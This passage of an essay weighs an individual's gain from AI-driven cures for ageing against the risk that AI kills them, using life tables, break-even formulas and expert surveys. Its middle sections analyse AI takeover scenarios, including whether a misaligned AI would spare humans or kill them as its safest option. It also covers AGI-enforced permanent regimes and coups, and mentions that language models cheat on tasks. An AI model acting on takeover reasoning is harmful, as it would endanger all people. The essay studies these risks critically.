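This evidence seriously weakens one of the optimists' arguments. Amodei calls a doubling of the lifespan "on trend", because life expectancy roughly doubled in the 20th century. At Davos in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said that if people would double the lifespan in a century without AI, AI might do it in 5 to 10 years. The demographers give good reason to reject the premise that lifespans would double in a century without AI. The 20th-century gains came largely from preventing early deaths, as Amodei acknowledges, and a society can only do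 that once. On present trends, compressing a hundred years of progress into ten would give people perhaps 25 more years of life.

Curing diseases one at a time will not make up the difference either. Olshansky compares it to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which the moles come up faster as the player gets older. A person cured of cancer at 85 still has an 85-year-old heart and brain. Most items on Amodei's list are cures of this kind, and only the last, slowing ageing itself, leads to very long lives.

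The forecasts cannot settle whether AI will produce a treatment for ageing. They extrapolate from a period when nobody had one, and Olshansky explicitly makes an exception for such a treatment in his conclusion. They are much more useful for estimating how long you would live without AI. They suggest that young adults in rich countries will live some years longer than today's old people, but should not expect ordinary medicine to add decades.

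A lifespan of 150 would also fall far short of 1,400 more years. A 35-year-old who would otherwise die at 75 would have 115 years left instead of 40, and the break-even risk would be about 65 per cent if the treatment were certain. Amodei relies on longevity escape velocity to reach the much larger numbers, and he says there is no guarantee that it is biologically possible.

### Longevity escape velocity

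Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to people's life expectancy for each year they live, so that their remaining life expectancy rises as they get older instead of falling. Take a woman of 70 who can expect 15 more years. If medical progress adds 0.2 years for each year she lives, she will have about 7 left at 80. If it adds 1.2 years, she will have 17 left at 80, more than she had at 70. At 70 she needs only treatments that keep her alive until better ones arrive, not a complete cure.

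De Grey explains it in terms of the mortality hazard. At the ages when most people die, the hazard rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine lowered it by about 10 per cent at every age, every year, the two would cancel out. A woman with a hazard of 2 per cent at 70 would still have a hazard of about 2 per cent at 80, instead of about 5 per cent. She would not be immortal, because a constant hazard of 2 per cent gives an average of 50 more years. For an average of 1,400, the hazard would have to keep falling until it was below a tenth of a per cent.

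Present progress is far too slow to reach longevity escape velocity, which requires the life expectancy of people who are already old to rise by more than 365 days a year. In the record-holding regions that Bonnet and colleagues studied, life expectancy at birth rose by 82 days a year for men and 49 for women.

According to de Grey, a small difference in age could greatly change how long someone lives. People who get the first treatments just in time may spend their extra 20 or 30 years frail, while people slightly younger never become frail. He calculated that if the risk of death kept falling by 10 per cent a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

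His forecasts have been less impressive. In 2004 he thought that with enough money, perhaps $100 million a year, researchers would probably treble the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years. The ten years passed without such mice. (He did not expect treatments for people for at least 25 years, and thought it could take 100.)

The deeper weakness is that escape velocity requires each new treatment to arrive before the last one stops being enough, and nothing in biology guarantees that this will keep happening. People of 150 may develop problems that nobody has ever seen. AI helps the argument most here, because it could supply the large, sustained research effort that the trend needs, but it would still have to study people of that age to find out for certain what kills them.

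### A ten-year wait at 80

Suppose transformative AI arrives today, goes well, and leads to a rejuvenation treatment in ten years, which would be extraordinarily fast by current standards. An 80-year-old would still have to live to 90 to get it.

The life table below assumes that the chance of dying at age 80 is 5 per cent, which is roughly typical of rich countries, and that this chance rises by 10 per cent a year, which is de Grey's figure.

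| Age | Chance of dying within the year | Still alive, of 100 people aged 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.0% | 100 |
| 82 | 6.1% | 90 |
| 84 | 7.3% | 79 |
| 86 | 8.9% | 67 |
| 88 | 10.7% | 55 |
| 90 | 13.0% | 43 |

If a treatment for ageing is ten years away, fewer than half of 80-year-olds will live to see it. If AI itself is ten years away and the treatment takes another ten, they have to reach 100, and only about 4 in 100 will. Those who die between the arrival of AI and the treatment die of old age even though AI arrived, and went well, in their lifetime. A healthy 25-year-old has only about a 1 per cent chance of dying during a ten-year wait.

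A wait lowers the break-even risk more when the treatment is less likely to work. The 80-year-old has a little over nine years left on average. If she has a 10 per cent chance of getting 1,400 years from a treatment available today, her break-even risk is 94 per cent, and a ten-year wait lowers it to 87 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the same wait lowers it from 60 per cent to 39 per cent.

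She also needs a different treatment from the 25-year-old. A drug that only slows ageing would leave her frail for longer, whereas it might keep the 25-year-old young until a better treatment arrived. Amodei is optimistic about preventing Alzheimer's disease but warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. Better treatments for heart disease and cancer could help keep her alive in the meantime. If they halved her risk of dying throughout the ten years, her chance of reaching 90 would rise from 43 per cent to about 67 per cent.

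### Other ways to live longer

The only alternative to transformative AI considered so far is an ordinary death. There are other possibilities, though none is close to certain.

Scientists might learn to treat ageing without general AI. The animal results are real, and the field has grown quickly over the past decade. Olshansky himself wants more research on ageing, but he wants it to aim at more healthy years and considers radical life extension an untested hypothesis. A 25-year-old can seriously hope that half a century of ordinary research will produce treatments in time, but that is very unlikely for an 80-year-old.

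Specialised medical AI could speed this up. Amodei points to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that a narrow tool can solve a problem people had struggled with for decades. Bostrom also thinks an anti-ageing breakthrough could come from AI short of AGI, most plausibly if AGI is several decades away. It is unclear whether narrow tools are enough, because Amodei's argument for very fast progress depends on AI that can do everything a biologist does. But Bostrom warns that specialised systems could also help more people make biological weapons.

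Cryonics might also lengthen your life. Organisations that offer it cool the body, or just the head, soon after legal death and store it at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, using chemicals to limit ice damage. Supporters argue that future technology might repair the brain if its structure survives. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving a pig's brain with its fine structure intact. The method first fixes the tissue with a toxic chemical, so it would probably be easier to scan such a brain and recreate the mind on a computer than to revive it.

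Critics reply that nobody has ever revived a human or any other mammal from this kind of storage. It is unknown whether preservation keeps everything that makes up a person's memories and character, and the organisation has to stay solvent until revival is possible. There is also philosophical doubt about whether a computer copy of you would be you. Amodei thinks uploading a mind is almost certainly possible in principle but unlikely within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. That delay would matter less to someone in storage than to a living 80-year-old.

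If you sign up for cryonics, you have a selfish reason to want AI to stay safe even after you die, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to revive you.

Any of these routes raises what you have to lose. Let *a* be the chance that you would get 1,400 years even if transformative AI did not arrive in your lifetime. You then stake 40 + 1,360*a* years on AI's arrival, instead of 40, and the break-even risk is

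1 − (40 + 1,360*a*)/(40 + 1,360*s*),

where *s* now covers every route that would be open to you if AI arrived and went well.

| Chance of a long life without AI (*a*) | *s* = 10% | *s* = 50% | *s* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 94% | 97% |
| 1% | 70% | 93% | 96% |
| 5% | 39% | 85% | 92% |

A small chance of a very long life without AI matters little if you are confident that AI would give you one, but it matters a great deal if you are doubtful. If you think AI has a 10 per cent chance of giving you a very long life and that you have a 5 per cent chance without it, AI only doubles your chance, and a 40 per cent risk is already too high.

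Another way to lengthen life would also make it less risky to wait for safer AI, because fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for AI would then carry about as much risk of death as waiting slightly less than 10 years does now. He adds that people would have a reason to be more patient as soon as they expected the drop, before it happened. No result in humans so far gives grounds to expect a drop of that size.

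## The risk that AI kills you

A woman with 40 years left to live would lose those 40 years whether AI killed everyone on Earth tomorrow or a bus killed only her. A calculation that counts only what happens to her treats the two deaths as equally bad. It leaves out her children, the other eight billion people and everyone who might have lived later.

The break-even risk is so high because she can gain 1,360 years but lose at most 40, however many other people the catastrophe kills.

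Economists can reach the opposite conclusion if they count the future welfare that extinction would destroy. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a planner who does this on behalf of all humankind. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) If the planner is realistically averse to risk, they would spend a great deal to make AI safer, and would often prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. That result reverses only if welfare can keep rising without limit as people get richer. Because the planner has far more to lose than one person does, they may refuse a risk even when taking it would raise the life expectancy of everyone alive.

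Critics who say that Bostrom's calculation measures the wrong thing are mostly objecting to this omission. Their objection is about what the world should do. But on the narrow account of self-interest, the danger matters only because AI might kill you, so only the probability of that counts.

### Losing control, dying, and being among the dead

Few people estimate an individual's chance of being killed by AI. People usually estimate how likely AI is to escape human control, or how likely it is to kill everyone, and readers often treat either figure as their own chance of dying.

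Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano's claim is about losing control of AI, which could happen without people dying.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster that kills billions or brings down civilisation is not extinction if anyone survives, and something else would have to kill the survivors. This makes extinction harder to bring about, but it shouldn't reassure you much, because you could die in a disaster that humanity survives. If AI killed half the world's population, you would on average have an even chance of being among the dead.

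Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI takes control. If it does, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that everyone dies, a 30 per cent chance that half of all people die, and a 30 per cent chance that nobody does. These figures are invented, but they show how far apart the probabilities can be:

| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes control | | 30% |
| Everyone dies | 0.3 × 0.4 | 12% |
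| You die | 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5) | 16.5% |

The last line assumes that you are an average person, but a pandemic might mostly kill the old, and a war might mostly kill people in large cities. You would also have to add the risk of disasters in which AI never takes control, such as a terrorist using it to design a virus. Growiec and Prettner leave accidents and deliberate misuse out of their takeover scenarios, and say that the total risk is therefore higher.

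In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates some of these outcomes separately. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30 per cent chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as a dictatorship, a partly misaligned AI, or a nuclear war along the way. Together, these estimates give a 44 per cent chance of a permanent disaster (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). But most people could survive a dictatorship, so his figures imply a risk of being killed closer to 20 per cent than to 44.

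### Whether a takeover would leave survivors

Bostrom says that, on his assumptions, the highest tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%", because it is far from certain that everyone would die. He cites Katja Grace, Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt. The debate is fairly informal, since Christiano's contributions are forum comments and Greenblatt's are unpublished notes.

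The usual reason to expect survivors is that an AI able to build industry throughout the solar system would need to give up only a tiny share of its energy and materials to leave eight billion people alone. So even a slight preference for keeping people alive, perhaps left over from training on human writing, might be enough for it to spare them.

Sparing people could be risky for an AI during a takeover, when it might still be weak enough for them to fight back or build a rival. Killing them could then be its safest option. Growiec and Prettner also expect a conflict over the energy and raw materials on Earth, where the AI would start. They add that surviving the takeover might only postpone extinction, because the AI could act against people later, after learning something new or gaining a new capability.

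Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for pessimism would also rule out the leftover preference. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* summarises their thesis that engineers grow neural networks instead of designing them, cannot inspect what such a system is planning, and cannot count on it to keep its trained goals once it can rewrite itself. If this is right, there is little reason to expect even a faint regard for people to last. An AI could spare people using few of its resources, but that doesn't show that it would, just as a billionaire's ability to pay your rent doesn't show that they will.

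So the disagreement is largely about whether training leaves some lasting concern for people. Alexander notes that language models seem surprisingly friendly, though many also cheat on tasks. Their friendliness is only weak evidence for the hopeful side, because nobody has seen how such a system behaves when it no longer needs people.

Even if people did survive, that alone would not support Bostrom's figure of 100 per cent. Suppose a takeover is certain and half of all people die in it. If the survivors each get 1,400 years, the average is 700, far more than the 40 they had before, but if they only live out their ordinary 40 years, the average is 20 and the takeover is a loss. Bostrom's claim therefore requires the AI to treat people's ageing as well as spare them. Treatment might also take it very little effort, but an AI that merely tolerates people has no obvious reason to provide it.

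### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. Grace, whom Bostrom cites on survivors, led all four surveys, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The group ran the latest one in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent answered, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

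The researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

The question combines extinction with disempowerment that people might survive, so none of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone. The respondents may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Nobody knows what the 90 per cent who did not answer would have said.

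People who work on AI safety tend to give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential security answered a similar question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25 per cent. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from present models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

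Some insiders give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 per cent with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's figure comes from a series of interviews with current and former lab employees. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the makers found people through their own contacts and ended up with many members of safety teams. We therefore can't infer from the series what lab employees think in general.

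Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were less worried. In February 2025 their mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 9 per cent, of which AI accounted for about 8 percentage points, according to Growiec and Prettner. But forecasters there compete for points, which would be worthless after such a catastrophe, so the points give them little incentive to predict one.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, which is closer to what an individual needs to know. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, cites this work and concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high.

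An AI "catastrophe" can be far smaller than human extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if the world carried on as usual. Examples of such outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and a purely financial catastrophe would not kill anyone.

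### From an estimate to your own risk

Estimates of extinction risk can change enormously with the wording of the question. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question. The effect was much larger in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published the same year. The median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they gave odds of one in some number. Many respondents evidently had no settled probability in mind.

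The estimates also cover different periods and conditions. To compare a risk with the break-even risk, you need the chance that AI kills you *if* transformative AI arrives in your lifetime. Hubinger's figure covers the next decade whether or not such AI arrives. If he thought transformative AI had an even chance of arriving by then, and that only such AI could kill everyone, his 10 per cent would imply a 20 per cent risk if it arrives. An estimate that runs to 2100 includes disasters that would happen after many people now alive have died of something else.

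The numbers are therefore much too rough for anyone to work out whether their own risk is 10 per cent or 20 per cent. But they are good reason to reject an estimate near zero, since many people who know the technology well, including some who earn their living from it, take the danger seriously.

Fortunately, you may not need a precise figure. With 40 years left and the chance of 1,400 used earlier, you can work out how likely the long life has to be for a given risk to be worth taking in average years:

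| Chance that AI kills you | Chance of the long life needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 1% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 95% | 56% |

Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-five chance of giving them the long life gains years on average, whether Hubinger or Irving is right about the danger. Which of them is right changes the answer only for people who put that chance between about 0.3 and 3 per cent. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the argument fails for nearly everyone, even if survivors are guaranteed a cure.

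### The power to cure and the power to kill

The danger and the benefit both depend on how powerful AI becomes, but the table lists them separately, so you can combine a low risk from one expert with a high chance of a cure from another. An AI that could redesign human cells could probably also design the viruses that Hinton worries about, so an AI too weak to do much harm would probably be too weak to end ageing.

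The cure may also require giving AI the kind of access that makes it dangerous. Alexander describes a superintelligence that could fit a century of technological progress into a year if people gave it independent control of laboratories and factories. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push people into handing over such control, because anyone who insists on human decisions will fall behind. People could keep AI out of the laboratory and run its experiments themselves, but the cure would then take longer.

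Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. Strong AI has a 40 per cent chance of killing you, and a 50 per cent chance of giving you the long life if it doesn't. Weak AI does neither, and you live out your 40 years. If you average the risks and the benefits separately, you get a 20 per cent risk and a 25 per cent chance of the long life, which gives 0.8 × (40 + 1,360 × 0.25), or 304 years. That is too high, because all the benefit comes in the same cases as all the danger. The correct average is

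0.5 × 0.6 × (40 + 1,360 × 0.5) + 0.5 × 40 = 236 years.

In general, treating the risk and the chance of the long life as independent overstates the average by 1,360 times their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.05, so the error is 68 years.

An average of 236 years is still nearly six times what you had. The correction matters more when the cure is unlikely. If strong AI had only a 2 per cent chance of giving you the long life, using the separate averages would give an estimated gain of almost three years, but the true gain would be about two months. So someone who doubts the cure and worries about the danger should be especially careful not to estimate the two separately.

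### If AI comes early

The danger may also depend on when AI arrives. Alexander thinks the probability of doom is 20 percentage points lower with a very good safety team that has years to work than with a mediocre one rushed by its company. He also thinks longer timelines make both a pause in AI development and successful safety work more likely. If he is right, AI that arrives soon is more dangerous, on average, than AI that arrives late.

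If AI is riskier the sooner it arrives, old people face the most risk, because they will only see AI if it comes soon. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in the next ten years, with a 30 per cent risk, or a few decades later, with a 10 per cent risk. A woman of 25 will very probably be alive in either case, so if AI arrives in her lifetime, her risk is about 20 per cent. A man of 80 will almost certainly be dead before the later date, so if AI arrives in his lifetime, his risk is close to 30 per cent. He also has far fewer years to lose, so he can accept a higher risk.

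Early arrival could have advantages too. If AI comes soon, its makers will probably have built it with methods like today's, which have so far produced fairly friendly models, and nobody knows whether later methods would do as well. Between the last two AI Impacts surveys, the year by which researchers gave even odds of machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042, while their median estimate of the worst outcomes doubled. That fits the idea that early AI is more dangerous, but two surveys are hardly a trend. (How much safety each year of waiting might buy is a separate question, which matters most to people choosing between dates.)

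### Pandemics and wars

AI might also protect you from other disasters. Bostrom hopes an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. If transformative AI doesn't arrive in your lifetime, you face those dangers without its help.

Alexander estimates this risk with numbers he calls fake. If the world paused AI for 30 years, he thinks humanity would have a 5 per cent chance each of destroying itself through biological weapons, nuclear weapons and some kind of social decline. Together that is about half a per cent a year. This would add little to an 80-year-old's 5 per cent chance of dying within the year, but it would be about seven times a healthy 20-year-old's ordinary risk of about 0.07 per cent.

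An extra 0.5 per cent risk of dying in a catastrophe each year would cut the 40 remaining years Bostrom assumes to about 33. If AI removed this danger and gave people 1,400 years, the break-even risk would rise only slightly, from 97.1 to 97.6 per cent. But if AI cured ageing and left the danger in place, people would live for about 175 years on average, and the break-even risk would fall to 81 per cent. Protection from catastrophe therefore matters mainly because people would need it, as well as a cure for ageing, to live for 1,400 years on average.

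AI may increase these dangers before it reduces them. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, because systems just short of AGI could spread biological weapons, control swarms of drones or help to trigger a major war. Alexander worries that a country about to lose the race to superintelligence might be tempted to launch a nuclear attack on the country about to win. Your death in that attack would belong in your estimate of the risk even though no AI had turned against you, because without the race you would have lived.

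## Lock-in and outcomes worse than death

In the basic model, AI either kills you or gives you a long life that is worth having. But you could also survive its arrival, be cured of ageing, and then spend centuries in a world that is bad for you and that nobody can change. One commenter on Bostrom's paper complained that the analysis leaves out such outcomes, such as inescapable servitude. The commenter thinks they are typical of cases where alignment, the work of making AI do what people want, almost succeeds, because powerful people might get AI to do only what they themselves want.

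Another participant suggested that Bostrom had deliberately set the worst outcomes aside as too exotic for this paper. A third replied that fates worse than death happen every day, and that the medicine Bostrom hopes for would make far worse ones possible. That seems right, since a treatment that could keep you young for 1,400 years could also keep a prisoner alive that long.

### How a regime could become permanent

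Regimes usually end because rulers die, their successors want something different, subjects rebel, or a new technology or a foreign army upsets the balance of power. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could remove all of these causes.

Its most detailed mechanism comes from an earlier work, *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It then puts this AGI in charge of the police and the army, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places so that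 no single attack can destroy it. The AGI's interpretation of the constitution might still change gradually as it learns. To prevent this, the regime periodically reloads the original AGI and has it check that its successors still interpret the constitution as it does.

A single country could do the same within its borders, and two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

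Rulers might also stop dying. Forethought suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A cure for ageing, the same treatment that makes people hope for AI, would have a milder version of this effect. It would also give rulers a stronger selfish reason to hold on to power, because they could enjoy it for centuries.

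A regime could also ensure that all its subjects sincerely approved of it, and it would then have no need for secret police. Most new minds may be AIs whose makers choose their values, and parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's values as well. People might even edit their own convictions under social pressure, making their loyalty to a party or a religion impossible to shake.

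Outside shocks would also become rarer. Once people had invented nearly everything possible, no new invention could upset the order. If one power ruled the whole world, or if defence became much easier than attack, foreign armies would not be a threat either.

A regime would not need all of this at the start. If it can secure itself for 10 years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with longevity escape velocity, and thinks a regime could probably reach it already.

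These mechanisms depend on rulers being able to control their AI, so progress in alignment could make an AI takeover less likely but a permanent human tyranny more likely. They also depend on the rulers foreseeing every way their arrangements could fail, which nobody has ever done. But lock-in doesn't have to last forever to matter to you. *AGI and Lock-in* is about the very long run, whereas *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about the threat of lock-in, counts anything that stays stable for centuries. A regime that lasted 300 years would take up about a fifth of a 1,400-year life.

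### Coups and gradual loss of influence

A coup normally needs the help of thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If machines did their jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize power without anybody else's consent, and nobody would be able to take it back. Forethought thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and more likely than an average person to do something like torture their enemies for fun.

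People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing it. Governments now depend on people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. This gives both some reason to treat people well, but that reason weakens as AI takes over the work. Each step could look sensible at the time, such as when a company replaces its managers with AI because its rivals have. People might go on voting and owning property long after they had lost the ability to change anything important.

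The two routes would probably end differently for you. Institutions that no longer need you might let you sink into poverty or die, but they would have no motive to keep you alive and miserable for centuries, while a person with total power might have one.

We can only guess how many powerful people would want to mistreat people under their control. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant pointed out that servitude stops making economic sense once machines do everything better. The participant who had raised the problem replied that the powerful want to feel dominant, which has little to do with economics. A third said that many players of the computer game Minecraft have complete power over its villagers and don't torture them. Another participant admitted to having tortured some, and cited the way people treat animals as a reason not to expect kindness from anyone with that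 much power.

Given the economic argument, mass servitude is less likely than we would expect from history, but the argument is not very reassuring if a few people control everything, because the outcome would then depend more on their characters than on economics.

### Permanent orders, good and bad

A permanent order could be good for you. Forethought imagines that AI might one day enforce institutions based on the liberal values in the US Constitution, and many people would be glad to live under those institutions permanently.

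Someone who expects to live for centuries has more reason to want good institutions to be permanent than someone with a normal lifespan. Suppose a permanent tyranny has a one in a thousand chance of beginning each year. You would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing it begin if you lived another 40 years, and about a 75 per cent chance if you lived another 1,400. You would also live under it for far longer. A constitution that reliably prevented tyranny would therefore be worth far more to you with the cure than without it.

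A permanent order could also be mediocre. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects a surviving humanity to achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible future. That would be an enormous loss on the impartial view, but he adds that such a future can still be wonderful compared with the present. Your own interest depends on how the order compares with the 40 years you would otherwise have had, and even a drab world could easily be better for you than those years. If life in it were only a tenth as good as yours is now, 1,400 years of it would still count as 140 present years, and the break-even risk would be 71 per cent. Under the formula, the 40 ordinary years are better only if life in the permanent order is less than about 3 per cent as good.

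It can be hard to tell whether a social order is good or mediocre. One participant in the discussion imagined the head of an AI company as god-emperor of a luxurious utopia, with everyone brainwashed into being grateful for their eternal life. The participant thought this was arguably much better than the present world, with its death and suffering. A hedonist could agree. But if knowledge and freedom are good for you whether or not you miss them, the utopia is considerably worse than it feels. Desire theorists have to decide whether to count desires the emperor implanted.

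The third case is an order in which your life is worse than not living. This is a much stricter condition than tyranny. Most people who have lived under dictators have had lives worth living, with friends, children and decent meals. So the chance of a permanent dictatorship, or of humanity losing control to AI, is a poor estimate of the chance of a fate worse than death. The chance of such a fate must be smaller, and could be much smaller.

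### The formula with three outcomes

Let *x* again be the probability that AI kills you, and let *y* be the probability that it leaves you with a bad life as long as the good one. A good year counts as 1 and a bad year as −*b*, so *b* is the number of good years it takes to make up for one bad year. If AI arrives, your average is

(1 − *x* − *y*) × 1,400 − *y* × *b* × 1,400.

That is worse than 40 ordinary years when

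*b* > (1 − *x* − *y* − 40/1,400) / *y*.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent risk of death and a 1 per cent chance of the long bad life. The remaining 79 per cent chance of the long good life gives you an expected 1,106 good years, which is 1,066 more than the 40 you would have had anyway. The chance of the bad life gives you an expected 14 bad years. To cancel the whole gain, each bad year would have to be about 76 times as bad as a good year is good (1,066/14).

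If the chance of the bad life is 10 per cent, the gain falls to 940 years and the average number of bad years rises to 140. To cancel the gain, a bad year then only has to be about 7 times as bad as a good year is good.

| Chance of a long bad life (*y*) | How bad a bad year must be, if the risk of death is 20% | If the risk of death is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 770 times | 470 times |
| 1% | 76 times | 46 times |
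| 5% | 14 times | 8 times |
| 10% | 7 times | 4 times |

To judge whether 76 is a lot, you could ask whether you would accept one day of the bad life in return for 76 extra good days. Many people would accept a day of severe toothache on those terms, but many would refuse a day of torture, and some would refuse it for any number of good days. At *b* = 100, even a 1 per cent chance of the bad life is too high, however safe AI is otherwise.

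In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that, given how uncertain we are about ethics, bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If that range were also right for *b*, the verdict would stand at *y* = 1% and be in doubt at *y* = 10%. But his estimate covers only moral weight, not how intense the suffering would be. If an hour of torture is 20 times as intense as an hour of ordinary happiness, *b* would be 80 even with a weight of 4.

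The calculation looks more precise than it is, because nobody knows whether *y* is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and the difference moves the threshold from 76 to 770. The figures for extinction and disempowerment don't help us estimate *y*, because they don't count lives worse than death separately.

The formula also takes the cure for granted. If surviving into a decent world gives you only a 10 per cent chance of the long life, your average there is 176 years instead of 1,400. With *y* still at 1 per cent, the threshold then falls from 76 to about 7. (Doubts about the cure should usually lower *y* too, since nobody can suffer for 1,400 years without one. But a dictator might make sure that his prisoners got it.)

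The formula also simply adds up the years. It counts the thousandth year of misery as exactly as bad as the first, though a person might have grown used to it or been broken by it long before then. And it counts a 1 per cent chance of 1,400 bad years as equivalent to 14 bad years for certain, when a cautious person could reasonably fear the gamble much more.

### Escape, short misery, and tyranny without AI

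One reply is that people in an unbearable world might be able to choose to die. If that were possible in nine out of ten of the bad outcomes, *y* would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the risk of death would rise by 0.9 percentage points, and the threshold would go up from 76 to about 760. This is a serious reply to the fear of a world that is only neglectful or poor. It is weakest in the worst cases, because someone who wanted you to suffer would also want to stop you from dying, and a regime that could rewrite people's wishes could remove the wish to die. People may also choose to stay alive because they have family or hope things will improve.

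Bad outcomes may also be short. Wars and famines end, and rulers who don't care about you have no reason to pay for your rejuvenation. If the bad life lasted 40 years instead of 1,400, a bad year would have to be about 2,700 times as bad as a good year is good to reverse the conclusion at *y* = 1%. The worry therefore depends almost entirely on the bad life being both very long and very miserable. Cheap treatment makes that combination less far-fetched, though, since a regime might put the cure in everyone's water without thinking much about who would be better off dead.

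A world without transformative AI can also be tyrannical. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, so most people born there have never lived under anyone else. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause in AI development could require a strong system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. One of his critics replied that governments already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are no harder to control. That reply is reasonable for today's data centres, but if dangerous AI could one day run on ordinary computers, as Bostrom fears it might after a long pause, enforcement would have to be far more intrusive.

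However that dispute is resolved, a tyranny without the cure could hold you for only about 40 years. A 1 per cent chance of 1,400 bad years with AI averages out to 14 bad years, and the chance of 40 bad years without AI would have to be 35 per cent to match that. So the reply is strong against someone who fears AI only because it might strengthen dictators, but very weak against someone who fears being trapped for centuries.

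### Giving priority to suffering

Suffering-focused views hold that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. In their strictest form, only suffering counts, so happy years cannot make up for it.

The strict view removes most of the case for hoping when it is applied to one person's own life. The 1,400 good years have no value in themselves, so AI can offer only relief from the suffering in an ordinary life. Even if a successful AI removed all of that suffering, a 1 per cent chance of 1,400 bad years would outweigh the benefit if a bad year held more than about three times as much suffering as an ordinary one (40/14). The threshold was 76 when good years counted.

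Few people can accept the strict view for themselves, because it implies that a painless death tonight would be no loss to anybody. Milder versions still count happiness but give suffering extra weight, which means choosing a large *b*.

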